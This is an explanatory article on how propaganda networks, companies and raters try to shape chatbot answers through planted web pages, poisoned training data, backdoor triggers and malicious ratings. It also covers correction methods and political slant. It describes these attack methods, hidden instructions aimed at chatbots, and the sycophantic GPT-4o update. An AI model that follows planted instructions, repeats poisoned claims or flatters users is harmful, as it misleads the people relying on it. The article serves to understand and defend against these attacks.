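The best-known attempt to influence chatbots comes from the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites copy their material from Russian news agencies, official websites and pro-Russian social media accounts. Few people read them. Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*, report that some of the sites get only about 1,000 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT gets more than 14 million visits. Analysts therefore suspect that the articles are meant for software. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

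In March 2025 it seemed he might be right. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

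A few weeks later, a second group of researchers found a figure of 5%. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They ran each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern because answers vary between attempts. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim. Another 30 or so linked to a Pravda site without endorsing what it said, and about a third of those created a false balance by treating the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

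More than half of the gap between 33% and 5% seems to come from requests for propaganda. NewsGuard tested each of 15 claims in three ways. The first asked neutrally whether the claim was true, the second assumed it was, and in the third, someone posing as a propagandist asked for text repeating it. The chatbots went wrong about 16% of the time on the first two versions, according to an unpublished figure NewsGuard gave Walter and Muros. For the overall rate to reach 33%, they must have gone wrong on roughly two-thirds of the propaganda requests. Chatbots that write propaganda on request are a real problem, but they aren't misleading the person who asks for it.

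The remaining gap, from 16% to 5%, is harder to explain. Alyukov and colleagues tested fewer chatbots, and three of their 13 questions were about claims that reputable outlets had already widely debunked. They also complain that NewsGuard counted some answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check its count. The 5% figure is based on only 13 questions, and results varied between chatbots, with Gemini supporting the false claim in 13.5% of its answers.

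Alyukov and colleagues also disagree with NewsGuard about the cause. They attribute the errors to *data voids*, which are topics with few good sources, rather than to a successful campaign. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none came from the three questions on widely debunked claims. Lawfare describes the same pattern in NewsGuard's own tests. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered in many languages, every leading chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

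The two explanations partly overlap. A network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many obscure topics, whether or not it planned to be, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create data voids on purpose. Their evidence counts against the idea that sheer volume can drown out good reporting, but it doesn't rule out the network having an effect where good reporting is missing.

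### One page on an empty topic

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how easily someone could fill a data void, meaning a topic that nobody has written about. They invented 56 harmless claims on such topics, including a supposed rule that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published a single web page for each claim, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material from the planted pages appeared in 31% of the answers. The chatbots gave a warning with only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited.

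The rate was 42% for the 41 pages that had been submitted to search engines or would be indexed automatically. Given the overall figure, the other 15 pages, on new sites that search engines had to find unaided, almost never worked. The main obstacle is therefore getting a page indexed. Neither the choice of chatbot nor a sceptical tone in the question made a large difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects.

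These claims had no competing sources, which is unusual for a contested fact. The people asking also had to know the invented term or claim, so a real manipulator would first need to spread it some other way, such as by posting in a parents' forum. But a mid-sized company's products can come close to these conditions. If the only pages about a gas heater are from the manufacturer, a few shops and one campaign group, the answer to "Is this heater safe?" may depend on which of these pages the search finds.

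What a model says may also depend on just a few lines of a web page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with web search often answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages. The paper points out that a model can then repeat misleading text from an extract. By the same reasoning, a model could miss a correction further down the page.

### What the 2026 audits add

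Three audits from 2026 used newer chatbots and different kinds of question. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent falsehoods from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, but left out the propagandist's version of the question. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

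NPR scored strictly, and many of the remaining answers were muddled rather than simply false. Meta AI repeated a fake magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, but said in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Unlike most audits, NPR's also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often.

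Demos, a British think tank, tested how AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body that poses as a human rights group and is under EU sanctions. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. Miller, who co-wrote the study, says in *AI Manipulation* that they collected 3,000 answers from five models. *Дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

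The highest figure comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream outlets did not. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, a figure that includes answers that named the source and added a warning. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation, much as a Wikipedia editor might have done.

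Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times GDI asked about the village, ranging from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. Across all the questions, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, which are fairer figures to compare with the other audits.

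| Audit | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, including requests to write propaganda | 33% repeated the claim |
| Walter and Muros, on the same audit | The neutral and leading questions only | About 16% wrong |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent claims, neutral and leading questions | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |
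| Demos, 2026 | 50 claims from one propaganda body | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Only claims that mainstream outlets had not covered | About 70% repeated the claim, and 20% to 34% presented it as true |

These numbers can't be used to infer a trend over time, because the choice of questions affects the results more than anything else. None of the audits used a representative sample of what people ask. Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare", and Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Without that data, nobody outside the companies can tell whether these failures affect one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million.

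### Paying for a better answer

Companies have a more direct reason than governments to influence chatbots, since a recommendation can bring in a sale. Firms now sell *generative engine optimisation*, which means writing and placing web pages so that chatbots will find and cite them. Miller counts more than 50 such firms and gives a projection that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034, though forecasts like this are often too high.

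In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place. The trick took him 20 minutes, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were soon describing him as a champion. Like Guerra and colleagues, he had picked a topic about which little else had been written, but the BBC also found examples of people manipulating answers about health and personal finance. Some companies hide instructions in their material that tell chatbots to remember the company as a trusted source, according to The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026). Google told The Tyee that it had long experience fighting this kind of abuse and had already acted against low-quality lists that promote particular brands.

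Much of this work is honest. A heater company that publishes its safety tests in a form chatbots can easily read helps readers, even if it hopes to sell more heaters. But a chatbot may treat the tests and a paid article the same way, and the user may never see the difference.

The effects of retrieval can also fade quickly. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had changed too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in the first five months of a trial. Some chatbots began giving correct answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept giving the wrong ones. So an outsider with a sound correction can use this route too, if they can publish it where a chatbot will find it and rely on it. That is much easier for NPR and Full Fact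 than for a family whose heater caught fire.

Blocking bad sites may not change a model's answers much. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to tell whether the difference is real). Other sites presumably carried the same claims. Whoever compiles such a list must also decide which sources are reliable, which Larry Sanger and Wikipedia's editors disagree about.

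### A hidden trigger and a changed belief

Blocking a site at search time does not undo what a model has already learned from its text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 planted documents were enough to compromise every model, though 100 were not. The experiments covered 72 models of four sizes, and 250 documents worked about as well on the largest as on the smallest, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

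The models learned a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the user's text contains a particular trigger phrase. They produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

The trigger phrase meant nothing special elsewhere in the training text, so no other document taught the model to respond to it differently. But every page that says the heaters caused four fires contradicts the claim that they caused eleven. People also ask about heaters in ordinary words, not with a secret phrase. The number of documents needed to change what a model says about a contested fact therefore probably depends on how much has been written about it, and could be far higher than 250 for a well-covered topic. For an obscure topic, the experiment gives no reason to think the number would be high.

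The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later stages of training, such as preference tuning, and earlier studies disagree about this. They did find that more training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had planted it.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) overstates this research when it argues that only full retraining can remove harmful content from a model. DFRLab, an Atlantic Council unit that investigates influence campaigns, looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It found 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The archive holds billions of pages, though, and many developers filter it before training.

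DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from those pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. Instead, it gave the model the first sentence of older articles to see whether it would produce the rest. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl had also saved most of a Chinese-linked network's pages without their content, because of how the pages were built.

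A model that can finish RT's article also doesn't necessarily believe it. The model may have been trained on just as many rebuttals, and might still call the story false when someone asks about it.

### State media as training data

The strongest evidence that outsiders have changed models through training data involves text written mostly for human readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for material from China's state-coordinated media (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

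They then further trained an open model with 13 billion parameters on this kind of material. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

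This experiment comes closer to changing a model's belief than the backdoor does, because it needed no trigger. But it doesn't measure how a commercial model acquires its opinions. The researchers added concentrated documents at the end of training, whereas a developer mixes such documents with trillions of words of other text and then trains the model further. They also measured how favourable an answer was, which can change without any fact in it being wrong.

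To connect the experiment to real products, Waight and colleagues asked commercial chatbots the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer was which, rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, repeated them on current models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

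Languages differ in many ways besides who controls the newspapers, so comparing countries can't establish the cause by itself. The researchers say in Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, so they rely on the combination. Together the studies are persuasive because they show that the material is in the training text, that such material can shift a model's answers, and that commercial models lean in the direction it would be expected to shift them.

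Few interested parties could copy this method, because it requires years of control over much of what people publish in a language. That is easier in a language with few independent outlets, just as a small group could take over Croatian Wikipedia but would have had far more trouble with the English edition. Fact-checkers can influence the training text too. NPR describes research by Morgan Wack at the University of Zurich and colleagues, who found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about a falsehood once the articles are in its training data.

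### A hundred bad ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that someone who rates a model's answers can teach it something new, even though they control only the question and the rating. The researchers worded questions so that the model would sometimes give a false answer and sometimes a true one, then approved the false ones. Training on those ratings made the false answer more likely, even when the question was later asked in a normal form.

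The training methods they used compare the updated model with the original. Each answer has a score:

> *r* = log(the updated model's probability of giving the answer ÷ the original model's probability)

If the probability of an answer doubles from 10% to 20%, *r* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If the probability doesn't change, *r* is zero. A method called KTO uses ratings of single answers, raising *r* for those rated thumbs up and lowering it for those rated thumbs down. Another method, DPO, uses pairs of answers and raises the *r* of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

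The main experiment used KTO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, including 200 malicious ones meant to teach it that an invented animal called a "wag" existed. Given a choice of two statements, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the training and between 51% and 65% afterwards, depending on the wording of the malicious questions. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%, so at the lower end the training had removed the model's preference for the true statement without giving it a clear preference for the false one.

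A separate test used fake financial news, such as a sharp fall in share prices. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false statement 73% of the time, up from 34% before. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to counteract them. If that holds at a larger scale, a developer could not rely on honest users outnumbering dishonest ones to protect the model, and the outcome would depend heavily on how the developer counts the ratings.

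The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots normally do. In the tests with invented animals and fake news, the model mostly went back to what it had said before the training. Even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The attack was also weaker under DPO, where the model chose the false statement in 11% of the multiple-choice tests and included it in 5% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable, which is hard to reconcile with multiple-choice rates of 11% under DPO and 51% or more under the other method.

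Insecure computer code was an exception. After 200 malicious ratings out of 2,000, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers' explanation is that the model could already write such code and the ratings only had to reinforce it, whereas the wag was new. A model has usually been trained on both sides of a contested fact, so ratings that favour "eleven fires" would strengthen an answer it could already give. The heater case might therefore resemble the code more than the wag, but no experiment here tested that.

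All of this happened on small open models. Commercial developers collect far more ratings and may filter them in ways outsiders can't see.

### When ordinary users did it by accident

The clearest case of ratings changing a widely used model, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, involved no attack. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI, the new signal from thumbs ratings and the other changes had each looked helpful alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

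OpenAI's routine tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went ahead with the release. A shift in behaviour can therefore reach the public despite a large developer's checks, though because of the other changes, it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed to the shift in this case.

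The change in GPT-4o affected conversations on every subject, so users noticed it almost at once and OpenAI could withdraw it within days. A campaign to change the answer about one make of heater would leave other answers unchanged, so its effect might reach fewer people but last much longer.

A sycophantic model's answers favour whichever interested party is asking. The heater company's staff will read that there is no established safety problem, the campaigners will read that there were eleven fires, and each side will think the chatbot supports it.

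A user can get a similar result within a single conversation by insisting. Everything the user writes becomes part of the text the model works from, and a model trained to please may abandon a correct answer after enough objections. But a model should change its answer when the objection is right, and asking a chatbot to think again often helps. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer when he asks the chatbot to try again and look at the evidence and sources. Unlike an insistent user, he doesn't tell it which conclusion to reach.

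Insisting on an answer normally changes it only for the person who insists. If that person also rates the answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, which could change what other users are told. A campaigner who in good faith argues a chatbot into saying "eleven" and then clicks the thumbs up has done roughly what Hillel and colleagues did deliberately.

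## What happens when a model's errors and slant go uncorrected?

Suppose investigators obtain the other seven burnt heaters and find that none of them started a fire. The campaign group withdraws its figure of eleven and apologises. Chatbots could still repeat the old number for years, even though nobody defends it any more.

### Why a refuted claim survives

A model's training data ends on some date, its *knowledge cutoff*, and nothing published later changes its weights. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The gap between the cutoff and the present is short at first, but it grows for as long as people use the model.

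The next model may repeat the mistake, because few websites amend old articles. If 400 web pages give a figure as eleven and ten report its retraction (invented numbers), a model that learns by predicting the next word will probably still favour "eleven". On Wikipedia, Timothy Messer-Kruse could at least see the sentence he objected to and argue with the editor who restored it. Chatbots have no shared page where people can do this, and most people who get the wrong figure have no reason to doubt it.

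Web search can fill the gap if the model uses it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections. Many of these questions obviously needed recent information, such as who was running in 2026, whereas a question like "How many fires have these heaters caused?" contains no hint that the answer has changed. Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

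A model may not accept a retraction even when it is in the prompt. Developers want models to resist planted falsehoods, but a model has little to check a new claim against except what it learned in training, so it can reject surprising news that is true.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how readily models adopt statements that contradict their training. When a false statement appeared as a single sentence, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, treated it as fact 77% of the time. The rate fell to about 40% when the same claim came in a news article or policy document, because the model more often attributed the claim to the document. This caution isn't necessarily a fault, since a Wikipedia editor might also attribute a surprising claim to its source. After further training, the model adopted the claims at least 69% of the time in every format. Because the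 claims were false, a developer who used this training to make a model more open to corrections could also make it easier to fool.

### Rewriting one stored fact

Instead of waiting for the next model, a developer can try *knowledge editing*, which means changing a specific fact in an existing one. The best-known methods change a few of the model's own weights. One of these, ROME, works roughly as follows:

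1. Researchers find a layer of the model that strongly affects the answer "eleven".
2. They record the list of numbers, or vector, that enters part of this layer when the model processes the heater's name. This vector, *k*, works like a key. The layer multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*, and the result, *Wk*, carries information about the heater.
3. They search for a different result, *v*, that would make the model answer "four".
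4. They change *W* just enough for *k* to produce *v*.

A simplified version of the last step is:

> new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new table by *k* gives exactly *v*. The results for other inputs also shift, in proportion to their overlap with *k*. If the vector for a rival company's heater has an overlap of 0.3, its result shifts by 30% as much, and the model may change its answer about that heater too. ROME's full formula limits how much the results for common inputs change. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains.

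Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define four tests of an edit, which would look like this for the heaters:

| Test | Example question | Result wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How many fires have the heaters caused? | Four |
| Generalisation | What number of fires is down to these heaters? | Four |
| Locality | What is the capital of Peru? | The same answer as before |
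| Portability | Have the heaters caused more than ten fires? | No |

Recent editing methods do well when researchers ask the edited question directly. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three of them on a model with 8 billion parameters. AlphaEdit changed the most answers. After its edits, the model gave the intended answer in its own words 78% of the time, up from 18% before, and 68% of the time when the question was reworded. AlphaEdit scored 96% when tested as in some earlier studies, which feed the model the correct beginning of the answer as it writes.

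Gu and colleagues then made the edited models choose between the old answer and the new one. The models picked the new answer much less often than expected from their results on standard tests, and the researchers call this *surface compliance*. Hillel and colleagues found the reverse with malicious ratings, which changed a model's multiple-choice answers but had little effect on its free text. A developer therefore needs to test a correction in several formats before announcing that it worked.

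Editing can also damage unrelated abilities. Ren and colleagues offer an explanation based on how unevenly a model uses its internal vectors. The activity in a layer varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure an edit's relative effect in a given direction as:

> *R* = √*n* × |*c*| ÷ σ

Here *c* is the size of the edit's effect in that direction, and σ ÷ √*n* is the usual size of the activity there, measured over *n* samples of text. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, σ ranged from about 4,900 down to 0.00004. An effect too small to notice in the strongest direction could therefore be far larger than the usual activity in the weakest. Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry anything important, so this doesn't prove that such an edit does harm. Their experiments are more direct evidence, because every method that edited the weights damaged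 core abilities, and a simple retrieval system did better than all of them under every condition tested.

Newer editing methods cause less damage. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two older editors reduced a model's accuracy on three language tasks to almost zero after 100 edits, whereas the new method kept it within one or two percentage points of the original after 500. In *FisherEdit* (2026), another new method made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text as edits rose from 200 to 1,000. These results measure how well a model's other abilities survive editing, so they don't show that a model edited to answer "four" will also stop describing the heaters as unusually dangerous.

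For a single disputed figure, retrieval is usually the better first step. The developer can add the investigators' findings to a store of documents that the chatbot consults. The change takes effect at once, can come with a citation and is easy to reverse. But it only works when the chatbot looks the subject up, and an interested party may be able to plant pages in the same store. Retraining can change related answers too, since the model learns from many texts that draw out the consequences of a fact. It is much slower, and it fails if the old claim still dominates the data. It makes sense to do both, using retrieval for the months until the next model is ready.

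### Measuring slant

Slant is harder to identify than a single factual error, such as a wrong number of fires. It is spread over thousands of answers, each of which may be accurate, so a developer has to define neutrality before measuring how far a model departs from it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions produced more biased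 answers than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes recipes and computer code, the estimate is weak evidence of how often political responses are biased. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and is mainly trying to stop certain behaviours. The bigger problem for contested facts is that the five faults don't include being wrong. A chatbot could calmly tell everyone that the heaters caused eleven fires and get a perfect score. OpenAI also left web search out of the test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, still refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no newer scores.

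Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines neutrality as equal treatment of opposing political views. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair, for example, asked for the case for a Democratic health policy and the case for the Republican alternative. A grader model checked whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison somewhat favoured Claude because its system prompt asked it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

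Anthropic's 2026 models score about the same on even-handedness, with 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. They differ more in how often they mention opposing views. The Claude Opus 5 system card reports that Opus 5 did this in 75.8% of its answers on Claude.ai, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8.

Treating both sides equally suits questions about values, but when the evidence strongly favors one side, two equally persuasive essays create a false balance. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

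Both companies rely on AI graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human raters in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. This agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but they could share a blind spot. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

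In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments. On 18 of the 30 questions, people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated Gemini the most neutral and OpenAI's models the most slanted. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived.

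In this study, an answer counts as neutral if readers across the parties see it as neutral. That standard is reasonable for the study's topics, which were mostly trade-offs between values that facts cannot settle. It would be a poor way to decide how many fires a heater caused, because voters in both parties could be wrong about the number.

A later test shows how much the result depends on the method. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put the study's questions to current models for *The Washington Post* and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and relaxed its conditions one at a time:

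| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul's test | 80% | 43% |
| Word limit removed | 62% | 17% |
| All style instructions removed | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

Some slant remained. Under a stricter scoring method, which counted any preference and not just a missing side, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, compared with 30% of Claude's. To remove fringe questions, the essay kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats took the left-leaning position and at least 30% of Republicans took the right-leaning one. Like Wikipedia's editors, its author had to decide which views were prominent enough to count.

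Some of this slant may not be an error. The essay suggests that models defer to expert consensus, which sounds liberal in American politics on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. It also suggests other causes, such as developers' liberal workforces and training against bigotry that also makes models wary of ordinary conservative views. A developer should want to correct the effects of the workforce and the training but not the deference to experts, and a single slant score can't separate them. Schaul reports that many scholars argue political neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side.

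### When model text becomes a source

An uncorrected answer can also lead to new pages that appear to support it. A journalist asks a chatbot about the heaters and repeats the answer that they caused eleven fires. A shop copies the figure into its safety advice, and the developer of the next model collects both pages for training data. A Wikipedia volunteer can recognise six copies of one agency story, but nothing on these two pages shows that the figure came from a chatbot.

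Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop could fix a false belief in place. In their mathematical model, every user keeps collecting accurate but noisy evidence about some quantity. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. The users treat it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, and so they count their own opinions twice. The outcome depends on:

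> number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

A trust of 1 means taking the other party's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by their trust in the model and by the model's trust in them. If this product is below 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, early mistakes gain weight faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group grows more and more certain of something false. With 100 users, a trust of 0.09 in both directions gives a product of 0.81, so the group arrives at the truth, while a trust of 0.11 gives 1.21, so the early mistakes persist.

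Such a small difference in trust matters in the model partly because the model leaves out most of what corrects people's beliefs, such as fact-checkers and an AI's access to its own evidence. People may also give an opinion poll of millions less weight per person than a talk with five friends, so the weight per person multiplied by the number of users doesn't necessarily keep growing as users are added.

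The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics, including population decline. The same model played an "authority" that summarised the group's views and presented them back. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme, which shows what can happen when nothing interrupts this loop. But the authority had no information except the group's own views, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust it.

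Evidence from real users is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what about 167,000 people wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over a year. Variety fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 ones. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as one would expect if newer models were feeding users' own ideas back to them. When the study followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

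Other things could have changed at the same time as the models, and Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. The study also measured how varied people's ideas were, not whether they were true. Nobody in the study came to believe a particular falsehood because a chatbot had learned it from other users. The loop is a plausible danger with a clear mechanism, but its real-world size is still unknown.

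### Whom a refusal favours

A developer that rejects every outside correction preserves the slant of the sources its model learned from, though it may see this as staying out of the dispute. In the heater case, the model's answers came from the campaigners who had published the most pages. Some of the content of models' answers about China's government comes from the state media that Waight and colleagues found in training data. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor, told Schaul that the data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people.

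The developer's employees have influenced the answers too, by choosing data, training raters and writing instructions. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall writes that without better tools, technology executives are effectively left to decide a model's ideological direction. Developers keep adjusting their models, so a ban on outside corrections means only insiders can correct them.

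Refusing to correct a model is still different from letting an interested party control its answers. Thousands of people wrote the training text, mostly without trying to influence a chatbot, and none of them could dictate an answer. If a developer accepts a company's correction without checking it, the company gets exactly the wording it asked for. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that developers can't eliminate political bias entirely because of how they train models, so an existing slant is not enough reason to accept whatever a critic proposes in its place.

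Banning corrections requested by interested parties doesn't stop them from trying to change a model's answers. A letter with good evidence no longer works, and one of the few ways left is to publish more pages before the next training run, which favours whoever can pay for them.

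## What happened when an AI system reviewed the corrections itself?

Wikipedia does not have enough volunteers to review every proposed correction promptly. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia where the company's AI model, Grok, does this job. Grok writes and edits the articles and decides whether to make the changes readers suggest.

Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal and called it "Wokepedia", as Adair (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. He still had Grok build Grokipedia by copying hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, which its licence allows, and adding material from elsewhere on the internet. Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and now has over 6 million.

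### From a highlighted passage to a decision

A reader who finds a mistake on Grokipedia highlights the passage and fills in a form with the proposed change. The suggestion joins a queue marked "in review". Grok approves or rejects it and gives a reason. Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this central reviewer with Wikipedia's decentralised editing.

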